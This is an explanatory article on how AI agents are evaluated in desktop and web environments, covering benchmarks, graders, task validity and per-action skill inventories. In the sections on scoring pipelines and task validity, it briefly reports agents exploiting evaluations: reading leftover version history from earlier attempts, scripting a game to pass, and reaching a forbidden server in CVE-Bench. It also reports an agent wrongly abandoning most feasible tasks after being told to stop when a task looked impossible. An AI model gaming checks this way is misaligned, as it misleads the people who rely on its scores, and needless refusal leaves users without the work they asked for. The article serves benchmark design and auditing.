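# Capability evaluation of AI agents in interactive software environments

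## The parts of an agent evaluation and how they produce a score

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it observe and act over many steps. Agents now operate browsers, desktop programs and business systems through clicks, keystrokes, code or calls to other programs. They fill in forms, edit spreadsheets, move files and send messages. A capability evaluation gives an agent a set of tasks in working software and measures how many it completes. A benchmark is a published set of such tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Developers and buyers use benchmark scores to compare agents and to guess how well an agent would do at work it has not attempted.

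An agent's ability is harder to judge than that of a model that only answers questions. To test a question-answering model, an evaluator needs a prompt, a response and a rule for marking the response. An agent changes the software as it works, so each step depends on the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) gives booking a flight and replying to an email as examples of tasks in which a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence. An agent can also fail because the software breaks partway through or the marking rule is wrong, neither of which reflects its ability.

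### The parts and the loop

The environment is the software that the agent operates, including its files, accounts, messages and starting state. The instruction states the goal in ordinary language. An observation is what the agent receives about the environment at one moment, such as a screenshot, and an action is one thing the agent can do there, such as a click. The harness is the code that connects the model to the environment. It supplies observations, offers actions, keeps the history and enforces limits. The trajectory is the full record of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded.

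Terms vary between authors. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a "trial" and divides the harness into an agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, and an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks, records the steps and collects the grades. The guide also points out that a test of "an agent" always measures the model and its harness working together, which readers of leaderboards easily forget.

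Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, a benchmark of desktop tasks, describe an attempt as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. Write S for the set of possible states of the environment, O for the set of observations and A for the set of actions. At step t the environment is in some state sₜ, which takes in every file on the disk, every database record and every open window. The agent receives an observation oₜ, and this exposes only part of the state, as a screenshot of an inbox leaves out the messages further down. From the instruction, the current observation and whatever history the harness keeps, the agent chooses an action aₜ. A transition function T then gives the next state:

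sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

The loop repeats until the agent declares the task done or impossible, or reaches a step limit. Xie and colleagues set the limit at 15 steps, which they judged enough for most of their tasks. An agent that needed 20 steps to complete a task would therefore have failed it.

What remains is a success function G. In the simplest case G takes only the final state sₙ and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, a benchmark of web tasks, use a more general form that takes the whole sequence of states and actions:

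G(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ)

Some tasks cannot be graded from the final state of the environment alone. Finding the name of the customer with the most cancelled orders does not change the shop's records, so the grader has to read the agent's answer. Other instructions restrict the method. In one OSWorld task, the user wanted a two-second section cut from a video with GIMP, an image editor, but the agent used ffmpeg, a command-line tool. A grader that inspects only the saved video cannot detect which tool the agent used.

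The headline score is the average of G over all tasks. If G is 1 when an attempt passes every required check and 0 otherwise, this average is called binary completion. Some benchmarks also report a partial score, which is the weighted share of a task's checks that the attempt passes, averaged over tasks.

### One task from instruction to verdict

WebArena consists of working websites, including an online shop, a GitLab site for software projects and a discussion forum modelled on Reddit. One of its 812 tasks has this instruction: Post to ask "whether I need a car in NYC".

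Before the attempt, a script resets the websites to a fixed starting state. The agent then receives the instruction, the address and content of the current page, and the open tabs. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the content came as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that browsers supply to screen readers. The tree lists each link, button and text box with its role and label, and the harness numbers each one. The agent can click, hover, type, scroll, press key combinations, switch tabs or go to an address. To press the button numbered 1582, it writes "click [1582]".

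In a successful attempt, the agent might find the forum about New York, open the form for a new post, type a title and the question, and submit. After each action, the website responds and the harness returns a new tree. The agent stops after submitting the post.

The grader then finds the address of the latest post, opens that page and extracts the text. The attempt scores 1 if the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC".

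These two checks take almost no compute to run, and they accept any route through the site. They also test what is on the forum itself rather than what the agent says in its closing message. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. But the checks do not match the instruction perfectly. The instruction doesn't name a forum, so an agent that posted a sensible question in a general travel forum would fail. An agent that wrote "Do I need a car in New York City?" in the right forum would also fail, while a post complaining about the cost of parking a car in NYC would pass. An otherwise passing attempt would still pass if the agent deleted an older post along the way, because neither check covers the rest of the site.

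### Screenshots, page structure and code

The same task can make quite different demands depending on how the agent reaches the software.

An agent that works through screenshots and clicks receives an image and returns screen coordinates and keystrokes. This works with almost any program that a person can operate, including old business software with no other interface, but the agent has to find the right coordinates for each click. When Xie and colleagues sampled 550 failed attempts by agents built on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, more than 75% contained inaccurate mouse clicks, often even though the agent's plan was sound.

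An agent that is given the structure of a page does not have to work out where on the screen to click. It reads the accessibility tree, or the fuller code of the page (the document object model, or DOM), and picks an element by its number, as in a multiple-choice question. These descriptions can be long. *Mind2Web* (2023), a collection of tasks on real websites, describes pages with thousands of elements, too many to give a language model at reasonable cost, so it used a small model to filter the elements before a larger one chose among them. Some programs also provide a poor accessibility tree or none.

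With code or tool calls, the agent can skip the visible interface by running a command or calling a function that a program offers to other programs. The ffmpeg attempt succeeded this way, so it is little evidence of whether the agent can use an image editor. Many environments offer both a visible interface and a way to run code or call tools. OSWorld, for example, has a terminal on the same desktop as the office programs.

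The choice of channel changes scores substantially, and the direction is hard to predict. On OSWorld in 2024, GPT-4V completed 5.26% of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.17% when it also received the accessibility tree. The same addition lowered the score of Google's Gemini-ProV from 5.80% to 3.48%. The channel also affects speed and cost. Anthropic found that its browser agent did better by extracting the page text when summarising Wikipedia, and by taking screenshots when shopping for a laptop case on Amazon, where the full page code is very long.

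### From World of Bits to hour-long workflows

Early research on web agents faced the problem that websites change. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) wanted realistic tasks with a clear definition of success that other researchers could repeat. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real websites, and the project stored the network traffic to make an approximate offline copy of each site. A copy can only return pages that somebody visited during the recording, so an agent that takes an unrecorded route cannot continue. The project also produced MiniWoB, which avoided this problem by using small artificial web pages that respond fully to every action and grade the agent automatically. Its successor, MiniWoB++, grew to 125 such tasks. These tasks were easy to repeat and grade, but they looked very little like real websites.

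*Mind2Web* returned to real websites, with over 2,000 tasks from 137 websites in 31 domains, according to *Synapse* (2023), a paper on prompting agents with earlier trajectories. Some test tasks come from websites and whole domains that are absent from the training data. The agent predicts one action at each step of a recorded human demonstration, without operating the site, and the scoring compares that action with what the person did. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which tested a web agent this way, reports that an agent therefore fails a step if it picks an element that does the same thing but sits deeper in the page code, or if it clicks on a text box before typing when the benchmark expects it to type immediately.

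In WebArena, Zhou and colleagues replaced frozen pages with working websites, which they built from open-source software and filled with data from real sites. They graded what the agent achieved rather than whether it followed a single correct path. To test agents beyond the browser, Xie and colleagues put a complete Ubuntu desktop inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a script can restore to a saved state, and wrote 369 tasks across browsing, office work, email, image editing and programming. Many tasks start with files open and work half done. Thirty are impossible, and the correct response to those is to say so. The median task took a person 112 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for a sample of WebArena tasks.

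By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, had reached 83.5% on a repaired version of OSWorld, but high scores on tasks of a minute or two were little evidence of how an agent would handle an afternoon's work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab, has 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents take more than 250 steps on an average task, compared with about 30 before. The benchmark adds partial scores because pass/fail grading gives the same zero to an agent that did nothing and one that missed only a final verification step. In the simple loop the environment waits for the agent, but in some of these tasks new messages arrive while the agent works, or the agent has to ask a simulated user a question.

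### A score as the output of a pipeline

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score is the output of a pipeline that runs from building the tasks through recording the attempts to grading and reporting them. A low score may not mean that the agent lacks an ability, because a fault at any stage can produce the same zero. Anyone tracing a bad result should check the task, environment, harness, grader and report separately, since each needs a different remedy.

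An agent may fail because the task is flawed. One OSWorld task concerned the computer's battery percentage, but the virtual machine had no battery data to read, so no agent could have passed. The environment can also fail during a sound task. One agent, using the open web to answer a question about restaurants, got an error at one search engine and then met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated visitors out, at Google. The *OSWorld* project page warns that eight tasks involving Google Drive may not start properly, for instance after a change of network address.

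Harness faults are harder to spot because everything appears to work. Zhou and colleagues told their agents to stop if a task looked impossible, which was reasonable because some tasks were. The GPT-4 agent then wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done. When the researchers removed the instruction and kept the same model, the agent's overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 77.78% to 44.44%.

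A grader can fail a correct answer. Dong and colleagues describe a WebArena agent that was failed even though it correctly listed the five posts, among the top ten, that recommended a single book. They re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the attempts the grader had rejected a valid result, and in 4.7% the task or its environment was broken. The samples were small, between 23 and 57 attempts per benchmark, and the error rates ranged from none in 24 for WorkArena, a benchmark of business software, to 21.7% for WebArena. These results show that wrong fails are common on some benchmarks, but they are not enough to correct published scores. The audit did not cover passes, so it gives no estimate of how often graders pass work that should have failed.

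An environment that does not reset fully between attempts can raise a score as well as lower it. Anthropic noticed in some internal tests that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

Reporting is the last step where an evaluation can go wrong. OSWorld's maintainers let teams leave out the eight Google Drive tasks, so a percentage may be based on 369 tasks or 361. The maintainers ask teams to state which. A single average also doesn't show why a score changed. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe developers of coding agents who change the harness, see a benchmark score move by a few points, and don't know why.

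These faults can lower a score by more than half. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher found ambiguous instructions, tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Anthropic advises reading trajectories before trusting a score, and treating a task as probably broken if a strong agent fails it on every one of many attempts.

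## Stating the capability and building tasks to measure it

The claim that an agent "can use a computer" is too vague to test, because it covers both renaming a file and preparing a company's tax return. An evaluator needs a claim that a result could prove wrong. The claim should name the work, the software, the interfaces the agent may use, the help it may receive and the standard of success. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for developers, which includes specifying the capability they want to evaluate and explaining why their tasks measure it.

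A testable claim about office work might be that, given a written request and a travel policy, the agent can submit a correct expense report through a company's web portal. The agent works on an Ubuntu desktop with screenshots, a mouse, a keyboard and a terminal. It has 500 steps and may ask the employee questions, but gets no other help. The expense report is correct only if every amount, account code and attachment is right.

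Changing any part of this statement can change the result. If it does not specify which interfaces the agent may use, two agents may pass the same task in quite different ways. On *OSWorld 2.0*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or direct calls to programs in 77 of 108 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 15. A high score for GPT-5.5 would therefore be weak evidence that it can work through menus and buttons.

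Help includes any hints in the prompt. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, gave every model a command line so that none had an advantage. It also gave the OpenAI and Qwen agents a short hint about combining the command line with the mouse and keyboard, but gave the Claude agents no hint because they already balanced the two. The choice is defensible, but readers comparing the scores need to know about it.

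### Live websites, self-hosted copies and synthetic sites

The evaluator next decides where the agent will work. For web tasks, they can send the agent to live websites, host copies of real sites on their own machines, or build synthetic sites for the test.

Live sites have the variety and complexity of the real web, as *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out, but the results are hard to repeat. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, and that changes to the sites had made 22% of the tasks in another, WebVoyager, out of date. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of Mind2Web's original tasks went out of date within two years. An agent's score can therefore fall even if its ability hasn't changed.

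Desktop benchmarks can have this problem too. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in the original OSWorld, often because the grader looked for page elements that no longer existed. This lowered the agent UI-TARS's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that anti-bot measures will become stricter, which would make live testing even harder.

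Some tasks can't be tested on live sites. An evaluator can't let an agent experiment with a stranger's bank account, so live benchmarks mostly avoid tasks that need a login. *SentinelBench* (2026), which tests agents that wait for an event and then respond, adds that benchmark traffic loads public sites and may break their terms of service. Its tasks also need events to occur at set times, which a live site can't guarantee.

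Self-hosted copies solve most of these problems. The evaluator controls the data, resets it after each attempt and can let an agent spend money or cancel bookings without harming anyone. But the copies are hard to build. Nobody can reproduce all of Amazon, so *WebHarbor* started from its tasks and built only the pages, records and functions they needed, along with plausible wrong choices so that the right one wouldn't stand out. Coding agents wrote the sites and people checked them. In a pilot of 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as dead buttons.

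The final set of 153 sites took 57 contributors about five months. Each site went through two or three rounds of review at one to two hours a round, or roughly 300 to 900 hours of review in total. Even a good copy is incomplete. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) used coding agents to recreate 149 sites. Human reviewers rated the sites' appearance 4.7 out of 5 but found that only 90.3% of the functions they tried worked. An agent that takes a sensible but unexpected route through a copy may need one of the missing functions and fail where it would have succeeded on the real site.

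Synthetic sites are much cheaper. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports $1.93 and about 20 minutes per site. It compares this with the roughly 1,800 person-hours spent on OSWorld's 369 tasks, nearly five hours each. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) produced 1,040 task environments for $80 in model fees. These prices don't include the kind of human review that WebHarbor's sites needed.

Automatic checks can partly validate tasks. Yuan and colleagues generated 1,260 tasks on synthetic sites, then had an agent replay the intended solution to each one in a browser, and only 934 passed. They also added pop-ups, cookie notices and slow loading, because controlled sites usually lack them and so make agents look more robust than they are. A successful replay shows that a task has a working solution, but it isn't evidence that anyone would need the task done.

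Self-hosted copies are usually best for comparing agents over several months, ideally with a few live tasks to check that the results carry over. Synthetic sites suit experiments that need many controlled variations. Evaluations can also mix these options. OSWorld 2.0, for example, hosts its own copies of the services that hold a task's records but lets the agent search the open web.

### Where OSWorld 2.0's tasks came from

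The XLANG Lab wanted long workflows for OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026 with 31 self-hosted web services. In these workflows, later steps depend on earlier ones, and the necessary information is scattered across files, messages and old records. Public examples are hard to find because such workflows often involve private data or in-house tools. People tend to publish introductory tutorials and questions about isolated problems instead.

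About 90% of the final tasks came from brainstorming and research by a small group of trained annotators. They learned each field by watching tutorials, reading documentation and trying the software. They then drafted tasks based on Reddit discussions, online tutorials and their work experience. A second annotator checked each draft for feasibility, overlap with other tasks and ambiguous grading criteria.

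The lab tried three other sources, and each supplied only a small fraction of the benchmark. Interviews with practitioners produced good ideas but took too much effort to scale up. Questionnaires were quick to send out, but respondents found it hard to judge how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions about missing context. Language models generated tasks quickly, but with unrealistic input files and workflows that combined unrelated operations. The tasks also didn't account for alternative solutions, so an agent could earn credit without doing the work. The lab kept model proposals only as a source of ideas.

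The tasks are therefore realistic in a limited sense. Most reflect how a careful outsider understands a profession after studying it, and a practising accountant or engineer might have chosen different ones.

The benchmark's median of about 1.6 human hours is also less precise than it sounds. Two annotators each gave a time range for every task, such as 10–30 minutes or 2–5 hours. The lab took the midpoint of each range and, where the two differed, combined them with a geometric mean. If one annotator's midpoint was 45 minutes and the other's was 90, the task's time would be

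√(45 × 90) ≈ 64 minutes

This is good enough to separate a two-minute task from a two-hour one, but not for finer comparisons, such as between a 90-minute task and a 100-minute one.

### Profiles, messages and a simulated user

A task can serve as a test only if the environment contains everything the work requires. The XLANG Lab gave each task a user profile and kept names, dates, amounts and earlier submissions consistent with it across email, bank statements and files. The annotators used or adapted real documents where possible. They also renamed most of the copied services, such as Gmail to MailHub and Chase to VaultBank. This makes an agent less likely to go to the real site after closing a tab.

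A script can load each service's data before an attempt and read it afterwards. Several attempts can run on the same site at once without mixing their records, because the site stores each attempt's records under a separate identity.

In ten of the tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. One asks an accountant's agent to complete a purchase-order form according to a manager's rules in a team chat. Partway through, the manager grants an exception for a camera. Later, another message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the rules only once, at the start, will submit the wrong orders even if it follows those rules exactly.

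Other tasks have a gap that only the user can fill. In one visa application, the applicant needs to show $18,000 in funds, but the bank certificate on file shows $12,000, so the agent should stop and ask the user. A language model plays the user and answers only from facts that the annotators supplied for that task. The lab chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this role and tested it at 20 points in each of 20 tasks. Human annotators judged every response reasonable.

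### The expense claim, step by step

One OSWorld 2.0 task closely matches the capability statement at the start of this section. The user has attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and given a talk at Stanford. The agent must claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation through the ExpenseFlow portal. According to the instruction, receipts are in MailHub, charges are in VaultBank, more material is on the desktop, and a reimbursement guide is already open. The agent should consult an earlier claim for personal details.

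In the attempt the lab describes, the agent begins with the guide. By step 9 it has found the rules for attachments and the account codes, including 10120 for conference airfare and 10148 for the subsistence allowance. It then opens the inbox, which holds messages from the conference, an airline, Stanford and Airbnb.

At step 97 the agent opens a receipt for three nights in San Diego, at $1,230.62. At step 102 it opens another for four nights in Menlo Park, which lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes before the total of $2,353.99. An agent that copied the first amount, the room charge, would claim too little.

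At step 139, the agent opens the previous claim to find the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. At step 249, it filters the bank records by travel and finds two flights and two Airbnb charges to compare with the receipts. At step 274, it runs a Python script in the terminal that assembles three Word documents with images of the evidence, one each for transport, accommodation and the purpose of the trip.

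By step 290 the agent is filling in the claim's first page, where it enters the cost centre, sets the currency to Hong Kong dollars and selects the overseas travel template. It then enters five expense lines, allocates the costs, attaches the documents and chooses an approver. At step 492 it submits the claim, one step before the attempt ends.

The attempt earned a partial score of 0.76 but failed on binary completion because the location for the daily allowance was slightly wrong and some images were missing from the attachments. By design, a new email can also change the claim while the agent works, and the agent should ask the user about inconsistent evidence.

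The task is hard to pass by luck because each application supplies something that the others lack. Simply adding the employee number to the instruction, for example, would have weakened the task, because the agent would not have needed to look for it in an old claim.

### A personal desktop and professional projects

MyPCBench is built around the desktop of a single user, Michael Scott, the regional manager of a paper company in the American television comedy *The Office*. He is already logged in to 17 copies of consumer web applications. His records include 1,812 bank transactions and 2,398 emails, and are consistent across applications. For example, a trip to Philadelphia appears in his accommodation bookings, bank charges, calendar, boarding passes, emails, chats and browsing history. Ordering food during a task adds a charge to his bank account and a confirmation to his inbox.

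Jang and colleagues based the 184 tasks on requests from users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They reviewed 2,749 requests and removed near-duplicates, requests that needed an application they had not built, and requests that no simulated computer could fulfil, such as "call my mom". They rewrote the rest to fit Michael's life. One task is to find out what he usually tips on food delivery. Another is to work out whether he can afford trips to both Jamaica and Barbados, given his credit-card balance.

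These tasks test whether an agent can work out what a user means from the user's own records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 46 steps on them, far fewer than the 318 Claude Opus 4.7 averaged on OSWorld 2.0. The requests are more likely to reflect what people want from an assistant, though only people who had already joined an agent community. Because the tasks use one famous character, a model may know from its training who Michael's colleagues are and need to search less than it would for a real user.

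More than 250 professionals contributed to the pool of 1,490 task instances in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which covers 55 fields. Many of the tasks are based on projects that had taken these experts days or weeks. An instance is one runnable case with its own input and output data, and several can come from the same workflow, so the pool contains fewer than 1,490 distinct kinds of work. The developers released 150 instances and kept most of the others private so that agents could not be trained on them. Another 323 were still awaiting final checks.

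A proposed task must use the software professionals would choose, produce a complete piece of work, and have a checkable result. Applying a colour filter to a video is too small, but moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race is acceptable because it combines tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching. "Design an RPG game with monsters" is not checkable because it has no objective target. Reproducing a particular existing game is acceptable because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original.

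That last example shows a limitation of accepting only checkable results. Reproducing a game is a different job from designing one, and a benchmark with this rule will tend to leave out work in which the professional has to decide what a good result would be. Agents' Last Exam also allows more routes to an answer than a test of desktop skills would. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public task instances in Agents' Last Exam. A high score would support a claim about producing professional work, but it would be weaker evidence of whether an agent can operate a program by mouse and keyboard.

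The table sets out the claim that each benchmark can test.

| | *OSWorld 2.0* | MyPCBench | *Agents' Last Exam* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 108 long workflows, mostly from trained annotators | 184 requests to a personal assistant | 1,490 instances of professional tasks |
| Software | 31 self-hosted services and many desktop programs | 17 copied web applications, LibreOffice and Firefox | Professional software on Linux or Windows |
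| Interfaces | Screenshots, mouse, keyboard and code | Screenshots, mouse, keyboard and command line | Screenshots, mouse, keyboard, command line, file edits and program calls |
| Help | A simulated user in some tasks | Background on the user | A task description and input files |
| Full success | Every checkpoint passed | Every item on the task's rubric passed | A full pass against an expert's reference or rubric |

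### Task validity

A clear claim and a realistic environment can still produce a bad task. Zhu and colleagues define task validity as the condition that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the target capability. Write C for "the agent has the capability", S for "the agent completes the task" and P for "the grader passes the attempt". Their two conditions for a rigorous evaluation are then:

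- task validity: C ⇔ S
- outcome validity: S ⇔ P

The first condition is that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the capability, and the second concerns the grader. If an agent without the capability can complete the task, the task has a shortcut and the score will be too high. If an agent with the capability cannot complete it, something is missing or impossible and the score will be too low. No real task meets the first condition exactly, because a capable agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. It is enough that capable agents nearly always pass and others almost never do.

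τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, has a striking shortcut. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the correct outcome is an unaltered booking. An agent that does nothing also leaves the booking unaltered. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, without reading any of the rules. A stricter grader could have prevented this by requiring the agent to explain why it refused, and Zhu and colleagues also count the case as a failure of outcome validity.

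Agents may also find shortcuts that the designers did not foresee. One OSWorld 2.0 task uses Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player must react to a moving screen. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by inserting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. Whether this is a shortcut depends on the capability statement. The script is a fair solution if the claim is that the agent can get a high score by any available means, but it provides no evidence of whether the agent can react in time using screenshots.

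Task writers can easily overlook missing information because they already know the answer. In the visa task, the missing $6,000 is a deliberate part of the test, and the simulated user can supply a new certificate. Without that user, the task would be impossible. Other gaps are accidental. In an OSWorld 2.0 video-editing task, the agent tried to open a tutorial and got a "Video not found" error. The task was still possible because the agent had the reference video it was supposed to reproduce, but it had to work without guidance that might have helped.

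A task can also be impossible even when its instruction is complete. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rate limits on WebArena's sites kept agents from finishing tasks. In Dong and colleagues' audit, broken tasks caused five of the 23 failed attempts on AssistantBench, which uses the open web. One of these tasks was the restaurant search that ran into a CAPTCHA.

The most direct way to check a task is to have someone other than its writer do it. OSWorld 2.0 had two annotators independently complete each task from start to finish, and revised or removed tasks that proved ambiguous or infeasible. MyPCBench had at least two of its authors run each task and confirm that every person and account it named existed, that the environment contained the answer, that a screenshot could settle each grading criterion, and that the task did not duplicate another. For Agents' Last Exam, engineers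 do a dry run and send incomplete tasks back to the expert who submitted them, and a committee of experts then checks the reference answer.

A task that people can complete may still not give an agent a fair chance. One OSWorld 2.0 task has a pop-up that moves around a hotel-booking page. A person can close it easily, but an agent that works from screenshots may click where it was a few seconds earlier. The XLANG Lab describes some tasks of this kind as structurally impossible for current screenshot-based agents, although Claude Opus 4.7 got past this pop-up in one attempt. The task is a reasonable test of acting on a changing screen, but it would be a poor test of whether an agent can choose the right hotel room.

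People are unlikely to find every shortcut, so trial runs with agents are also needed. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking for odd patterns in the results. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those may have shortcuts. In trial runs on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents consistently passed one type of attack, in which they had to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The agents could reach the server themselves, and blocking that route lowered their success rates by 10%.

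Including an agent that does nothing in these trials takes little effort and would have immediately exposed the problem in τ-bench. When results look odd, a person still needs to read the trajectories and find the cause, because deleting every task that agents fail would remove difficult tasks as well as broken ones. Repairs can also change scores, so the XLANG Lab gives each corrected version of OSWorld 2.0 a new release number. Each release has a fixed set of tasks, websites, code and system images, and the lab treats scores as comparable only within the same release.

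## Listing basic actions and testing each one

An agent that fails a long task may have had trouble with only a small part of it. In the OSWorld 2.0 expense claim, for example, the agent failed only because of one wrong location and some missing images. To find out which abilities an agent lacks, an evaluator can make an inventory of the basic actions that computer work requires and test or grade each one separately. A basic action is a short interaction with one purpose, such as setting a slider or filtering a table, and it may take several clicks.

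MiniWoB, a 2017 collection of small artificial web pages, was an early inventory of this kind. Many of its pages tested a single control, such as a slider or a drag target. But each page was a separate task, so success on one couldn't show whether an agent would set a slider correctly halfway through a hotel booking.

More recent inventories come closer to ordinary web use. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam et al., 2026) graded basic actions inside longer tasks on MiniWeb, a set of linked websites. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin et al., 2026) kept the tasks short but took its controls from the software libraries developers use to build real websites.

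### The case for an inventory

Guan and colleagues argue that whole-task benchmarks make the causes of failure hard to identify. An agent may understand the user's goal and still fail because it mishandled one date picker, and that mistake is hard to find in a trajectory of several hundred steps. If the agent fails a test of the date picker alone, there are far fewer possible explanations.

An inventory also reveals actions that whole-task benchmarks rarely require. Pham-Dinh and colleagues analysed the tasks in four web benchmarks and found that dragging made up only 0.3% of the interactions. An agent that couldn't drag at all would lose very little on those benchmarks, and its developers might not notice. One of the agents they tested, Fara-7B, has no drag action.

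The third use is in training. PrimBench is a benchmark that adds faults such as slow responses to web tasks. According to its documentation, developers who know an agent's weakest ability can aim training at it. Pham-Dinh and colleagues similarly used their list to generate practice examples for a small model.

An inventory of basic actions can help find faults even if its scores are a poor guide to how an agent will do on whole tasks. Predicting success on new work requires further evidence, and Guan and colleagues leave the link between component scores and whole workflows to future research.

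### How MiniWeb reached 37 actions

Pham-Dinh and colleagues found it hard to work out from first principles which actions a web agent needs, so they started with 15,727 existing tasks from WebArena, Mind2Web, WebVoyager (live websites) and WebShop (a simulated shop). Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each task with the interactions it required, such as "search by keyword" or "filter by price", and reused an existing label whenever one fitted. A person then decided which labels were duplicates, and the model labelled every task again from the fixed list. The second pass was needed because the list grew during the first, so a task's labels depended on when the model read it.

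A basic action had to have one purpose and one end state that a single check could verify. It also had to be small enough that splitting it further would leave only clicks, keystrokes and scrolling. Filtering hotels by price qualifies, but a single click is too small and planning a holiday is too large.

The first pass produced 139 candidates, which reflected what the source benchmarks tested. WebShop supplied 78% of the tasks, and nearly all of those involved searching for products and choosing options. No label covered drawing, uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell.

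The researchers then revised the list in group discussions. They merged candidates that differed only in the value chosen, such as "select by colour" and "select by size". They removed actions specific to a single site and added missing ones, such as drawing a signature. They also separated reasoning from physical interaction. For example, to open the cheapest flight, an agent has to find the lowest price and click a link, and it must pass a separate check for each. The revised list had 46 actions.

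The team used the list to plan 65 websites in 15 domains and specified which basic actions each site had to support. A coding agent wrote the sites, and people reviewed and fixed them. Six annotators then spent three months writing 369 tasks. They performed each task themselves and marked where every basic action began and ended. The team then dropped nine actions that annotators had used fewer than three times, which left 37 in seven families.

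Each basic action has its own check. If a task requires k of them, write Vᵢ = 1 when the agent passes the check for action i and Vᵢ = 0 when it doesn't. The success function G for the whole task is then:

G = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₖ

The agent completes the task only if it passes every check, but the result of each check shows where it failed. One instruction is to search a map for "coffee", set the minimum rating to 4.0 stars and open the page for Cedar Cup Coffee. Fara1.5-4B, a small model trained to operate websites, opened the right café but left the rating filter at "Any", so it failed the filter check and therefore the task.

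### Skill profiles and the trouble with dragging

Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran ten agents on all 369 tasks, using small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 4 and 9 billion parameters. Four were general models that can read images, and six were trained specifically for web or computer use. The table shows the two most successful agents and the average of all ten. Except in the first row, each figure is the percentage of basic actions in that family that the agent passed.

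| | Qwen3.5-9B (general) | Fara1.5-4B (web) | Average of ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks completed | 55 | 53 | 39 |
| Navigation | 71 | 79 | 63 |
| Text entry | 55 | 63 | 50 |
| Reasoning and reporting an answer | 60 | 64 | 47 |
| Forms | 62 | 58 | 43 |
| Selecting options | 60 | 54 | 41 |
| Files, clipboard and image editing | 61 | 55 | 38 |
| Dragging and gestures | 24 | 18 | 12 |

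Qwen3.5-9B and Fara1.5-4B completed almost the same share of tasks, but Fara1.5-4B did better at navigation and worse at selecting options. Pham-Dinh and colleagues treat this as an example of differences that a single score doesn't show. However, each figure comes from a single run and has a standard error of four or five points, so these differences of six or eight points could easily be chance.

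The result for dragging is much clearer. It was the weakest family of actions for every agent, with 12.4% success overall compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest family. It remained the weakest when the researchers counted only cases where the agent had passed every earlier action in the task, so earlier mistakes don't explain the gap. It was also weakest for all ten agents when a program graded the attempts instead of a model.

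However, the tasks contain only 17 instances of dragging (11 sliders and 6 signatures), so one extra success would raise an agent's score by about six points. That is enough data to show that all ten agents were poor at these gestures, but not to rank them. The general models averaged 18.0% and the specialised ones 9.0%. Pham-Dinh and colleagues take this as a sign that training on whole web tasks gives too little practice in rare actions, which is plausible but based on little data. The specialised average also includes Fara-7B, which could only score zero. Without it, the average would be about 11%.

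In 72% of failed drags, the agent reached the correct slider or drawing area but failed during the gesture or immediately afterwards. Agents typically plan the whole movement from one screenshot and see the resulting value only after they release the mouse, so a small error in distance produces the wrong setting. The 72% figure is approximate because it comes from a model's explanations of the failures.

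When agents did set a slider exactly, they often pressed the arrow keys or typed the value instead of dragging. These methods also give the user the right filter, but they don't show that the agent can drag. The true success rate for dragging may therefore be lower than 12.4%.

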